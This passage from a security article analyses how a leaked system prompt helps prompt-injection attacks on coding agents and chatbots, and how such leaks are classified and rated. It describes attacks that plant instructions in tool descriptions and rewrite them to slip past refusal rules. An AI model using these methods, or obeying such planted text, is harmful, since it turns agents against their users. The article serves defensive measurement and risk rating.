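Here e is the chance that the attacker's text reaches the model, and q₁ and q₀ are the chances that the model then does what the attacker wants, with and without the leaked fact. The chance that the action gets past every other check is s, and L is the loss if it does. These factors are multiplied, so the leak adds nothing if any factor is zero.

For a £200 refund in version B of Alder Outdoor, e and s are both 1. With these invented figures, the leak adds (0.2 − 0.0005) × £200, or about £40 per attempt, if the attacker has to supply every detail, and (0.2 − 0.1) × £200, or £20, if the model fills in the tool and the code. In version A it adds nothing, because s is zero.

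Most accounts of these attacks neglect the guessability condition, q₁ − q₀. It was weak for Windsurf's web tool, which any user could discover, and stronger for Cline's approval parameter. The facts Xie and colleagues had probably fell between the two. Researchers have begun to measure q₁ − q₀ in controlled tests, for instance with an attack called QueryIPI.

An application's design determines whether untrusted text can reach the model. In a public chatbot it always can, because anyone can type into it. Coding agents can limit what reaches the model. Newer versions of Cursor and Claude Code give the model only the names of outside tools, not their full descriptions, so it did not see the descriptions that Xie and colleagues had planted. With the same two Claude models, Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, the attack's success after the redesign fell from ten out of ten to one and two out of ten on Cursor,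 and from six and seven out of ten to zero on Claude Code. Newer models also helped in some cases, but the attack still succeeded every time on the new versions of Cline, Windsurf and Trae when they ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The last condition was not met at Eurostar, the train operator. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the security firm Pen Test Partners got past the safeguards of Eurostar's chatbot and extracted internal information about the system. The chatbot had no connection to sensitive customer data, so an attacker could do little with the information. Pen Test Partners warned that the flaws could become more serious if Eurostar later let the chatbot handle bookings or accounts. Alder would face the same problem if it moved from version A to version B, because someone who had read the refund rules a year earlier, when they were useless, could then use them to claim refunds.

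## How much does knowing the prompt raise an injection's success?

The largest measured effect comes from *QueryIPI* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, October 2025), which ran an automated attack on copies of five coding agents. The attack succeeded 20% of the time on average when the attacker hadn't seen the agent's prompt, and 70% when they had. These rates estimate q₀ and q₁, the chances that the model does what the attacker wants without and with the leaked text. Other experiments have given attackers smaller facts, such as the user's name or the subject of the task, and have mostly found gains of a few percentage points. Nobody seems to have repeated the *QueryIPI* comparison on the models of 2026.

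### How the QueryIPI test worked

The researchers built copies of Cursor, Copilot, Cline, Trae and Windsurf from leaked prompts and tool definitions, most of which came from the same group's earlier study of coding agents. All five copies ran on Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025. The attacker plants an instruction in the description of an outside tool that the victim has connected. An agent reads its tools' descriptions whatever the user asks for, so the instruction can take effect during any request. The attacker aimed to make the agent run a chosen command while answering an unrelated question.

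A second language model wrote the malicious descriptions. It started from a random string and wrote two new versions in each of up to 20 rounds. The researchers tried each version d on the agent with K practice requests, Q₁ to Q_K, and a third model scored each response from 0 (the agent ignored the instruction) to 100 (it issued the command). The search looked for the description with the highest total,

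S(d) = Σ_k s(Q_k, A_d(Q_k)),

where A_d(Q_k) is the agent's response to request k with the tool d connected. With two practice requests, the attacker could therefore see at most 80 responses before the real test.

Before the first round, the writing model searched the leaked prompt for the agent's command tool, how the agent calls it and anything that makes the agent ask for approval. It also copied the style of the existing tool descriptions. After a refusal, it searched the prompt for the rule responsible and rewrote its description to avoid that rule. Without the prompt, it apparently still saw its earlier attempts, their scores and samples of the agent's replies.

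The final test paired each of ten commands with ten user requests, for 100 cases per agent. A case counted as a success if the agent's first response issued the command, whether or not the command was then run. Most of the commands were mild, such as one that displays the current user's name, so the model had less reason to refuse than it would with a command that deletes files.

| Agent | No prompt | Related public version | Exact prompt | Gain from exact prompt |
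|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 6% | 80% | 93% | 87 points |
| Copilot | 34% | 85% | 70% | 36 points |
| Cline | 61% | 79% | 71% | 10 points |
| Trae | 1% | 76% | 73% | 72 points |
| Windsurf | 0% | 35% | 43% | 43 points |
| Average | 20% | 71% | 70% | 50 points |

### How much 100 cases can establish

The gain on Cline is small enough to be chance. The standard error of a difference between two success rates p₀ and p₁, each from n independent cases, is

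√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n + p₁(1 − p₁)/n) = √(0.61 × 0.39/100 + 0.71 × 0.29/100) ≈ 0.067,

or about 7 points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, so the true effect on Cline could be anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 23. On Cursor the standard error is 3.5 points and the gain is 87, which chance can't explain.

The cases weren't independent, however, because the attacker wrote its descriptions for particular commands. A bad description would tend to fail on all ten requests that shared its command. If ρ is the correlation between such cases, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 9ρ. An invented but reasonable ρ of 0.3 would nearly double the standard errors, to about 13 points for Cline. The gains on the other four agents would still be large relative to their standard errors.

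Two of the other differences suggest that chance played a larger part than the simple formula allows. The exact prompt did 13 points better than the related version on Cursor and 15 points worse on Copilot, and both gaps are more than two and a half standard errors. It is hard to see why having the exact text would make an attack less successful. It is more likely that the search, which has a random element, found better descriptions in some runs than in others. The paper does not report repeated searches, which would settle this.

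The average gain of 50 points is also a poor guide to the gain for another agent. Individual gains differ so much that, if the five agents were a random sample of coding agents, the 95% interval for the average would run from about 12 to 87 points. But the five were popular products whose prompts had leaked, so even that interval may be too narrow.

### Why the uninformed attacker did well on Cline and badly on Trae

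Xie, Liu and colleagues don't explain why the attack succeeded 61% of the time on Cline without its prompt. The attacker may still have had some information about Cline. Cline is open source, so its prompt may have been in the training data of the model that wrote the attack. The researchers' instructions to that model, as the paper summarises them, also call the agent's command tool `execute_command`, which is its real name in Cline. Cursor's was `run_terminal_cmd`. If the no-prompt version of the instructions kept this line, it gave the attacker the right name for Cline and the wrong one for Cursor. An attack can still work with a wrong name, though, as Mindgard's did on Cline.

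The 1% on Trae probably understates what an attacker could do with little information. The researchers also tested hand-written descriptions adapted from the group's earlier study. They succeeded 78% of the time on both Trae and Copilot, 38% on Cursor, 35% on Cline and 20% on Windsurf, an average of 50%. The writers had seen the leaked prompts, so this wasn't an uninformed attack. But on Trae and Copilot, these lightly tailored descriptions did at least as well as those from an automated search that used the whole prompt and two practice requests.

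The 50-point gap is therefore between an automated attacker that has the whole prompt and one that has none of it. An attacker who knows only the name of the command tool might do nearly as well as one with the full text, but the experiment did not test this.

### An old copy was enough

The related versions were public prompts similar but not identical to those in the simulated agents. The researchers chose them to imitate an attacker who finds an outdated copy online. On average, they worked about as well as the exact prompts, with success rates of 71% and 70%. The standard error of that difference is about 3 points, and perhaps twice that if cases with the same command are correlated, so the exact prompt could still raise the success rate by several points more than a related one.

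So once an older version of the prompt is public, keeping the current one secret does little to protect a developer from this attack. The attack relied on facts that seldom change between versions, such as how the agent runs commands and what it refuses. An old copy would be less useful to an attacker who needed an arbitrary detail that the developer can change, such as Alder Outdoor's code DMG-3.

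### Practice and the choice of model

More practice also raised the success rate. With the exact prompt, the average rose from 70% with two practice requests to 82% with four and 87% with eight. The researchers gave the attacker without the prompt only two practice requests, so it's unclear how much of the gap more practice could have closed.

The underlying model mattered at least as much. The researchers reran the descriptions that had averaged 87% on Claude 4 Sonnet on the same simulated agents with other models. The average fell to 40% on GPT-5, 21% on Grok-4 and 16% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, or 26% overall. On Copilot it fell from 85% to almost nothing. The agents' prompts hadn't changed, so an attacker who had the exact prompt but practised on the wrong model lost about 61 percentage points. Repeating the search on the right model could recover some of that loss.

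Xie, Liu and colleagues also tested real products, where their attack succeeded 50% of the time and the hand-written one 2%. Both attacks used leaked prompts, so the comparison doesn't measure how much a leak helps. The tests do show that descriptions developed on a copy can work on the real product, since they succeeded 63% of the time on Cursor and 72% on Trae.

The same test is a reason for caution about the 20% and 70% figures. The hand-written attack's success rate fell from 50% on the copies to 2% on the real products, while the automated attack's fell from 87% to 50%. An effect measured on copies may therefore be very different on real products, where nobody ran the no-prompt attack. All the evidence comes from one team, using one search method and one channel, which some newer agents have narrowed.

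### Names add little, and wrong names hurt

An earlier experiment gave the attacker much less information. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced simulated offices, banks and travel agencies for testing injections. The planted text, hidden in a tool's output, is written as an important message from the user to the model. The researchers varied the names used for the user and the model, and ran each version against GPT-4o.

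| Names in the planted message | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Neutral ("the user", "the model") | 45.8% |
| Correct user only | 46.1% |
| Correct model only | 44.8% |
| Both correct | 47.7% |
| Wrong user | 23.2% |
| Wrong model | 23.7% |

Knowing both names added 1.9 points, or about 12 successes in AgentDojo's full set of 629 cases. *CorrGRPO* (2026) reprints AgentDojo's results with their 95% intervals and gives 47.69 ± 3.90 for GPT-4o. The gain is therefore well within the noise, but the loss of about 22 points from a wrong name exceeds it.

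This asymmetry makes guessing a bad bet. If a correct guess gains 1.9 points and a wrong one costs 22, an attacker who is right with probability p gains on average only when

1.9p > 22(1 − p),

which means p has to exceed 92%. An attacker without the names does better to stay neutral. The measured value of knowing them thus depends on what the uninformed attacker does instead. It is 1.9 points against neutral wording, but about 24 points against a wrong guess. The same problem affects QueryIPI, where an uninformed model that invented details about Trae might have done worse than one that left them out.

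The 4.1-point gain in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* is no more certain. The success rate rose from 12.69% with neutral wording to 16.79% with both names right, and each wrong name lowered it by only 1.6 points. The main test combined 16 banking tasks with four planted requests, giving 64 combinations. If the names test used the same 64, the gain is two or three extra successes, and the standard error of the difference is about 6 points.

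It makes sense that a full prompt helps more than two names. A name changes only how the message addresses the model, so the planted request stays the same and the agent still has to work out which tool will carry it out. A full prompt lets the attacker fit the request itself to the agent's tools and rules. The two studies also planted their text in different places. AgentDojo used tool results, which the agent reads closely, and nearly half of its attacks worked with no special knowledge. Xie, Liu and colleagues used tool descriptions, which compete with the user's request and all the other tools. Text written for tool results almost never works there, so extra knowledge had more room to raise the success rate.

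Knowing the tools doesn't automatically help either. AgentDojo includes an attack that, according to *AttriGuard* (2026), also discloses the available tools. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports results for both this attack and the ordinary important-message attack. On GPT-4o-mini, the tool-disclosing attack succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 23% for the ordinary one. Both succeeded 20% of the time on GPT-4.1-nano and 1% on GPT-5-nano. These results cover only small models and fixed templates, but the lack of any gain makes sense because the agent already has the list of tools.

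### What the tests of 2026 varied

No published test from 2026 seems to vary how much of the system prompt the attacker knows while attacking current models. The closest is *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on tasks in finance, consulting and law. Each agent worked in a shared folder of more than a hundred files, where the attacker planted one more file. In one condition, the attacker knew three or four keywords from the user's request, such as a company's name, and used them in the planted file's name and text. In the other, the attacker used generic wording.

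| Model | Success with keywords | Success without | Agent read the planted text, with keywords | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 25% | 30% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50% | 45% | 85% | 70% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 60% | 55% | 100% | 95% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 75% | 60% | 95% | 80% |

In tests of four models by Yang, Bibi and colleagues, the attacker succeeded in 42 of 80 cases with keywords and 38 of 80 without, a difference that could easily be chance. They conclude that keywords generally improve the attack, but each percentage they report comes from 20 cases, so one case changes it by 5 percentage points.

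Agents read the planted text 76 times with keywords and 69 times without, and the attack succeeded in 55% of those runs in each condition. Any gain from the keywords therefore seems to have come from a higher chance that the text reaches the model (e in the earlier formula), with q unchanged. A leaked prompt could also raise e if it revealed which folders or web pages an application searches.

Knowing more didn't guarantee more success. In another comparison, one attacker knew the user's whole request and had watched the agent do the task once. This attacker hid the injection in a file the agent had read before, which worked 0% of the time on GPT-5.6 Terra and 10% on Gemini 3.6 Flash. The other attacker used a new file named after a few keywords, which worked 50% and 75% of the time, respectively. The attackers used different methods, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of knowledge,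 but it indicates that putting the injection in a poor place can outweigh the advantage of knowing a lot about the task.

An attacker who knows what the user is doing can also choose a goal related to that task. In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), injections that aimed to make the result of the user's task wrong succeeded 13.7% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol at the first attempt, compared with 0.8% for a fixed, unrelated goal. When the related goal was harmful, the rate was only 2.1%. Current models may therefore be more vulnerable to small, plausible deviations than older tests suggest, and knowing an application's rules would help an attacker think of them. However, the experiment varied the goal and not what the attacker knew.

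Even more detailed knowledge of the situation did not help the attacker in one small study. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) calculated how well an attacker would do by choosing the best style of planted message for each kind of task. The attacker would have done no better than by using one style throughout. The study had only four scenarios for each kind of task, and the calculation used existing results.

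### A test that would isolate the effect

A better experiment would keep the attacker, the target model and the number of attempts the same, and change only the part of the hidden context that the attacker can read. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test at Google DeepMind, which varied only whether the attacker could read the target's reasoning. The attacker, a group of AI agents that share notes while they search for an injection that works, had 150 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. Reading the reasoning raised its success rate from 89% to 91% on Gemini 3.6 Flash, from 30% to 32% on 3.7 Flash, from 27% to 39% on 3.8 Flash and from 0% to 8% on Gemini 4 Argon.

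Their other results show why the attacker has to stay the same. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, replacing a Gemini 3.8 Flash attacker with Gemini 4 Argon raised the success rate from 27% to 66%, far more than reading the reasoning did. Giving the attacker a library of strategies from earlier attacks raised the weaker attacker's rate from 9% to 27%, but the stronger attacker's rate only from 65% to 66%. If leaked prompts work the same way, they would help weak attackers most, so the experiment should include attackers of different strengths.

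The number of attempts can matter just as much. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), allowing up to 64 attempts raised the success rate from 2% to 31% on Claude Sonnet 5 and from 0.5% to 65% on GPT-5.5. A fair comparison also needs equal feedback between attempts. *CoER* (2026) tested an attacker with three tries against a small model and found that removing feedback lowered the success rate by about 9 points from 38.75%.

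Studies should therefore report results for several numbers of attempts, since a leak may save time without changing the final outcome. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in B attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^B. In the Alder Outdoor case where the assistant itself fills in the refund tool and the code, p is 0.1 without the prompt and 0.2 with it. The gap between the two attackers' chances of success is 10 points after one attempt and 26 points after five (41% against 67%). After fifty attempts it is less than one point, because both have almost certainly succeeded.

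Six conditions would separate the main possibilities:

| What the attacker can read | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|
| Only what any user can see | The starting point |
| An invented prompt of similar length | The harm from false information |
| The tool schemas alone | The value of knowing the tools |
| The rules, limits and codes alone | The value of knowing the policy |
| An older version of the prompt | Whether an outdated leak is enough |
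| The exact prompt | The full effect of a leak |

The attacker with no prompt should be free to ask the application what it can do, with each question counting as an attempt, because many public assistants answer such questions. The applications should be invented and their codes random, so that the attacking model can't know them from its training. Researchers should also record whether the target read the planted text separately from whether it obeyed. And each condition should run on the same scenarios, which allows a paired estimate. For N scenarios,

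Δ = (1/N) Σ_i (Y_i − Y′_i),

where Y_i is 1 if the attack on scenario i succeeds with the exact prompt and 0 if it fails, and Y′_i is the same for the attacker without it.

The 249 tools that Kurakin and colleagues generated automatically would suit this experiment. An attack counts only if the target calls the right tool with almost exactly the right arguments, so one group of attackers could see that tool's schema while another could not. The experiment would need more than their 100 scenarios. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 61% to 71%, the gain on Cline, an unpaired study would need about 350 independent cases in each condition. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% would take nearly 1,600. Adding user requests to the same ten commands wouldn't be enough, because those cases tend to succeed or fail together. The researchers would also have to repeat the attacker's search several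 times to measure how much its results vary by chance.

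## How should a particular leak be classified and rated?

A developer who finds their system prompt on a public forum can't wait for that experiment. They have to classify the leak to know what else to look for, and rate its seriousness to know how quickly to act. These are separate decisions because two leaks of the same kind can differ greatly in seriousness.

### What kind of event is it?

Security teams usually describe an incident in the terms of a public catalogue, so that they can compare it with other people's. Three catalogues cover attacks on language models, and each is organised differently. OWASP lists risks to an application. *ATLAS* (2020), from MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, sorts attacks by tactic, meaning what the attacker is trying to achieve at that step. MITRE last updated it in July 2026. NIST's taxonomy, set out in *Adversarial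 Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks on generative models mainly by the attacker's overall goal.

| Attack | OWASP's 2026 list | MITRE's ATLAS | NIST's taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt extraction | Hidden Context Exposure (LLM08) | Exfiltration, and also Discovery | Privacy |
| Prompt injection | Prompt Injection (LLM01) | Execution | Several goals |
| Jailbreak | No entry of its own | Defense Evasion and Privilege Escalation | Misuse |
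| Training-data poisoning | Data and Model Poisoning (LLM05) | Persistence | Several goals |

MITRE has two entries for extraction because people want prompts for two reasons. The entry under Exfiltration covers theft of the prompt as intellectual property. The entry under Discovery covers an attacker who reads the prompt to learn what the system can do and how to get around its guardrails. An investigator at Alder Outdoor with only a chat log couldn't tell which reason a customer had, and would do best to record both entries.

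Under Discovery, MITRE also includes finding out which tools an agent has, even by simply asking it, so the questions in Akamai's survey would count although they broke no rule. Using knowledge of the target to write an injection that gets past its defences is a separate technique, which MITRE calls *LLM Prompt Crafting*, and is the closest the catalogue comes to a targeted injection.

MITRE's catalogue labels each technique Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized. Injection, jailbreaks and training-data poisoning are all Realized, but the Discovery entry for prompts is Demonstrated and the Exfiltration entry is only Feasible. The Feasible label looks out of date, because Yang and colleagues extracted prompts from more than a thousand deployed applications and Bing Chat's instructions became public in 2023. A team shouldn't read it as a sign that extraction is rare or difficult.

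The catalogues disagree most about jailbreaks. OWASP treated a jailbreak as a form of prompt injection in its 2025 edition, and its 2026 list still has no separate entry for jailbreaks. MITRE separates the two but defines a jailbreak broadly, as overriding a model's safety behaviour "and/or guardrails" to get output it should withhold. It lists revealing system information as one possible aim. By that definition, a customer who talks the Alder assistant out of its rule against discussing refunds has arguably jailbroken it, even though the rule came from the shop and has nothing to do with safety training. NIST would treat the same event as a loss of privacy.

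NIST's taxonomy of attacks avoids some of this overlap because it separates goals from methods. Cisco, some of whose staff helped write the taxonomy, describes direct injection, data extraction and indirect injection as techniques that an attacker can use for one or more goals. But a team can't easily translate between NIST's terms and OWASP's. Invicti, which sells security scanners, reports in its summary *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that the new OWASP list has an appendix mapping its ten risks to nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and two NIST publications but not the taxonomy.

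MITRE has separate poisoning entries for training data, the documents an application searches and an agent's memory. In July 2026 it added another for the template that assembles the model's input. Some file formats package this template with the model's weights, so someone who downloads a doctored file gets hidden instructions in every conversation even though the weights are clean. Like poisoned weights, a doctored template can follow the model into a new application, so a developer also has to compare the template with the original to tell the two apart.

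### The flaw behind the leak

A developer who wants to prevent the next leak also needs to know which flaw allowed this one. The standard list of flaws is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which MITRE also maintains. Its entry for prompt injection, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, applies when an application builds its prompts in a way that prevents the model from distinguishing the user's input from the developer's instructions. According to a note in the entry, another entry may fit better if the main problem is a jailbreak, an outside source that the application shouldn't have trusted, or sensitive information placed in the prompt.

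For leaks, *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, a guide from SecureFlag, which trains programmers in security, points to CWE-200, a much older entry that covers any exposure of sensitive information to someone who shouldn't have it. If an injection reveals an API key, both entries apply. Blocking the injection or removing the key from the prompt would have stopped that theft, but only removing the key also protects it from other attacks, such as a break-in at the hosting provider.

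CWE is less cautious in the injection entry's example, which describes a joke-telling agent with a secret token in its system prompt. The agent repeats the token when a user asks about it. CWE first suggests instructing the agent never to reveal the token, and says that this leaves the risk "significantly mitigated". It then suggests a design that keeps secrets out of the prompt. The second repair should come first, because instructions like the one in the first have failed in hundreds of deployed applications.

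### OWASP's new scale

On 3 August 2026, OWASP published a new list that replaced the System Prompt Leakage entry with one on Hidden Context Exposure (OWASP, 2026). OWASP still advises developers to assume that outsiders can obtain the hidden context, but the new entry gives more detail on what a leak can lead to.

Invicti reports that the entry treats exposure as something that makes other risks worse. An attacker who knows an application's rules can target prompt injection more precisely. Knowing its tool schemas adds to the danger of excessive agency, OWASP's term for a model with more permissions or independence than its job requires. A leaked credential counts as a disclosure of sensitive information in its own right.

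An amplifier can't have one fixed severity, and the new entry's scale runs from informational to critical. According to SecureFlag, a leak is informational if the hidden context contained no secrets or security-relevant logic. It is critical if the context contained credentials or the application relied on secrecy to control permissions, and the leak could lead to large-scale data theft or greater privileges in a connected system. Invicti also counts a leak as critical if it could let an attacker run their own programs on the victim's computers. Neither company defines the grades in between, where most disagreements will arise.

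SecureFlag gives three scenarios at different points on the scale. In the first, a support chatbot's prompt states that customers with the tier code GOLD_42A go to a premium agent. An attacker extracts the code and uses it to pose as a premium customer. This works only if the application accepts the code from anyone who types it, in which case the code was serving as a password. In the second, the prompt or a tool definition contains an API key, which the attacker uses elsewhere. In the third, the attacker gets only the tool schemas. This reveals no credential and bypasses no rule, but the attacker now has tool names and parameters to target.

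The third scenario is the hardest to rate. The schemas help an attacker little if the tools only look up opening hours, or if any user could have guessed what the tools do. Rating a leak on this scale therefore requires knowing a good deal about the application. That makes the scale useful for deciding what to repair first, but it also means two companies could correctly give identical leaked text different grades.

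The entry's rank in the top ten doesn't show how severe a given leak is. Hidden context exposure fell from seventh to eighth, although its scope has grown and Meiri writes that it has gained prominence. Invicti explains that a vote among practitioners determined three-quarters of the ranking. The other quarter came from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. On the incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this to good defences. Another possible reason is that these databases mostly record flaws in software that people install, so an attack on one shop's chatbot would seldom appear in them.

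### Scoring the Open WebUI flaw

The usual system for scoring software flaws is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. One flaw that disclosed system prompts has an official CVSS score, and the calculation is short enough to follow in full.

Open WebUI is a free program that organisations install to give their staff a chat page for language models. Administrators can write a system prompt for each model. OSV's *Open WebUI Exposes System Prompt to Regular User [Non-Admin]* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, reports that when an ordinary user logged in, the page automatically requested a list of models from the server, and the response included the system prompt of every available model. The page didn't display the prompts, but users could read them with the tools built into any browser. The flaw affected every version before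 0.8.9.

The server caused this leak by sending too much, and the model played no part in it. OSV's entry cites OWASP's 2025 entry on prompt leakage and MITRE's techniques under Discovery, but not its technique under Exfiltration.

CVSS version 3.1, which the entry uses, adds a score for how easy the flaw is to exploit to a score for the damage. The first is

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 2.84.

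The four factors after the constant mean that the attacker can work over a network (0.85), needs no special conditions (0.77), needs an ordinary account (0.62) and doesn't need anyone else to do anything (0.85). The damage depends on the loss of confidentiality C, integrity I and availability A, each of which is 0 for none, 0.22 for low and 0.56 for high:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)].

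These constants apply when the damage stays within the flawed component. The final score is the sum of the two parts, rounded up to one decimal place. If there is no impact, the score is zero.

OSV lists a high loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity or availability, so the impact is 6.42 × 0.56 ≈ 3.60. The total of 6.43 rounds up to 6.5, which is medium on the CVSS scale. If the scorer had rated the confidentiality loss low, the impact would have been 1.41 and the score 4.3.

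That judgement is open to dispute. Under CVSS, a loss is high only if the attacker gets everything in the component, or gets something whose disclosure does direct and serious harm, such as an administrator's password. The attacker didn't get everything here, because the flaw didn't reveal the users' conversations and documents that Open WebUI also stores. Whether disclosing the prompts could do serious harm depends on what each administrator wrote in them. A scorer who has to pick one number for thousands of installations can reasonably assume a bad case, since some of those prompts may well contain a password. An organisation that knows its own prompts contain only formatting rules can use CVSS's local adjustments to set the loss to low, which gives a score of 4.3.

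OSV also lists manipulation of the model's input and output among the effects, but the entry's score includes no loss of integrity. The score is the better guide, since reading a prompt changes nothing. The user would have to do something else to manipulate the output.

### Should the score include the next attack?

Suppose a user of an affected installation reads the prompt, uses it to work out how to inject instructions, and gets a model to alter company records it can access. If the scorer adds a high loss of integrity to the original leak's score, the impact becomes 6.42 × (1 − 0.44 × 0.44) ≈ 5.18, and the score rises from 6.5 to 8.1, which is rated high. The following scores all assume the same ease of exploitation.

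| What the score covers | Confidentiality loss | Integrity loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leak of ordinary instructions | Low | None | 4.3 |
| The leak as OSV scored it | High | None | 6.5 |
| The later injection alone | None | High | 6.5 |
| A leak of ordinary instructions and the injection | Low | High | 7.1 |
| The leak as OSV scored it and the injection | High | High | 8.1 |

The combined score has some merit. Attackers do use one flaw to exploit another, and an organisation that urgently repairs only flaws scoring 7 or more would delay repairing the two that score 6.5.

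But giving the leak the combined score overstates what fixing it would achieve. If the administrator upgrades to version 0.8.9, users can no longer read the prompt, but the model can still alter the records, and somebody may get it to do so without the prompt. In the *QueryIPI* tests, the attacker without the prompt succeeded 20% of the time on average. Readers who saw the leak rated 8.1 could wrongly conclude that the upgrade had removed this danger. The organisation should also list the injection as a separate flaw, and the combined score would then count the same damage twice.

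The base score also doesn't measure how much the leak helps the attacker. It would be 8.1 whether reading the prompt raised the injection's chance of success by 50 percentage points or by 2, and measured effects vary at least that widely.

Analysts should therefore score the leak by what disclosure does on its own, and score the injection as a separate flaw. The CVSS user guide also lets them publish a score for the chain of flaws alongside the individual scores, and the 7.1 or the 8.1 belongs there. They should give a chain score only if someone has shown that the chain works on that application. Otherwise almost any leaked prompt could get one, because analysts can nearly always imagine a later injection.

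Someone who finds a live key in a leaked prompt can use it without exploiting a second flaw, so the access it gives is a direct effect of the leak and counts toward the leak's score.

CVSS can also give the same score to leaks with different consequences. Anybody can write to the Alder assistant without an account, which changes the factor of 0.62 to 0.85 and raises exploitability to 3.89. A low loss of confidentiality then gives 5.3. The leaked text is the same whether or not Alder's server checks refunds, so the leaks in versions A and B both score 5.3. An easily extracted prompt that contained only advice on tone would also score 5.3, and the only lower score available would be zero, for no loss of confidentiality at all. OWASP's scale can separate these cases because it takes the rest of the application into account.

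### How companies rate leaks

Companies disagree on how to treat leaked prompts. Alibaba and Baidu rated the leaks that Yang and colleagues found on their platforms as medium. According to Penligent, Anthropic's jailbreak framework doesn't count a leak of Claude's prompt as a cybersecurity risk.

Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws, have also differed in how they treat prompt leaks. In 2023, Microsoft's bounty program would consider a reward for getting its AI-powered Bing to reveal its internal prompts. Google's criteria from the same year covered prompt extraction only if the prompt contained sensitive information. OpenAI's excluded the content of prompts and replies unless the researcher showed a further security effect on one of its services. The companies may have changed these early rules since, so a researcher should check the current version before reporting a leak.

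Part of the disagreement probably comes from whose prompts are at stake. Alibaba and Baidu run platforms where customers write the prompts, and a weakness that exposes thousands of them is embarrassing whatever each one says. Anthropic was talking about its own prompt, much of which it publishes. Neither rating measures how serious a leak is for a particular developer on one of these platforms, because the platform's operator doesn't know which of the developer's controls depend on the prompt's text.

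Google's and OpenAI's 2023 rules both require more than the prompt, which fits OWASP's view. The rules also discourage people from reporting leaks that look harmless from outside. Someone who extracts Alder's refund paragraph can see the code DMG-3 but can't see whether a server checks refunds, so they may not know they have anything worth reporting.

### Five questions about a leak

A developer can rate most leaks by answering five questions in order.

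1. **Is the text genuine?** The developer can compare it with the original, including older versions. If the model invented it, there is no leak to rate. One real and arbitrary detail, such as a working code, is enough to continue even if the rest is made up.
2. **Does it contain live secrets?** These include keys and passwords, and also personal data and private documents. The developer should cancel any key at once and rate the leak afterwards, because a thief may try it within hours. The rating depends on what the secret opened or revealed while it was exposed.
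3. **Does any control depend on the text staying secret?** A tier code that gives premium access to anyone who types it is such a control. So is a refund code that only the model checks.
4. **Can untrusted text reach the model?** In a public chatbot it always can. An internal tool that reads only files written by trusted staff is safer, though a dishonest employee could still attack it.
5. **What can the model do that nothing else checks?** The developer should list the actions and the worst result of each, assuming that an attacker gets the model to cooperate.

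The answers also define the grades that summaries of OWASP's scale leave undefined. A leak is informational if the answers to the second and third questions are no and the model can do nothing harmful unchecked. It is low if the model can do harm but attackers learned little from the leaked text that they couldn't easily have found out otherwise. It is medium if the text contains something hard to guess that makes a harmful, unchecked action easier. It is high if the leak exposes a live secret or makes a control fail outright, and critical if the result is broad access to data or other systems.

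Here are the results for five cases. The fourth is an invented accountancy firm that ran an affected version of Open WebUI. Its prompts only set the tone and format of letters, and its models had no tools.

| Case | Live secret | Control that depends on secrecy | Untrusted text can reach the model | Harmful action nobody checks | Rating of the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder Outdoor, version A | No | No | Yes | None | Informational |
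| Alder Outdoor, version B | No | Partly | Yes | Refunds under £200 | Medium |
| Travel planner with a mapping key in its prompt | Yes | Yes, the key | Yes | Not needed | High until the key is cancelled |
| Accountancy firm on Open WebUI | No | No | Yes, from staff | None | Informational |
| Windsurf's code editor in 2025 | No | No | Yes | Sending data to outside servers | Low |

The two versions of Alder Outdoor show that the leaked text alone doesn't determine a rating. In version A, the shop could leave DMG-3 unchanged. In version B, the leak rates medium because the code gives a cheat a real advantage only if the assistant requires it, and each refund stays below £200. The missing server check is a separate flaw that should be rated high, because anyone with a convincing story can exploit it repeatedly, with or without the prompt. Changing the code would gain the shop some time, but adding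 the check would lower the leak's rating to that of version A.

For the travel planner, the second question determines the rating, and the last two hardly affect it. If the mapping key had given access to a database of travellers' bookings, the leak would have been critical. Once the developer had cancelled the key, only ordinary instructions remained exposed, but the developer would still need to check the mapping service's records to see whether strangers had used the key before then.

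The accountancy firm's rating is well below the 6.5 in the public database but doesn't contradict it, because the firm is rating a single leak whose contents it has read. The 6.5 covers a flaw in a product whose other users may have put almost anything in their prompts. The firm should still install the new version, because an administrator might later add something confidential to a prompt.

The Windsurf leak is the one people are most likely to rate too highly. It deserved a low rating because an ordinary user could have noticed most of what it revealed. The web-reading tool deserved a high rating, and hiding the prompt better would have left that dangerous tool in place.

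A rating holds only for the application as it was at the time of the rating. People may have kept copies of the leaked prompt, so Alder should rate the leak again if it gives the assistant a new tool, removes a server check or lets the model read product reviews.

### When an injection follows

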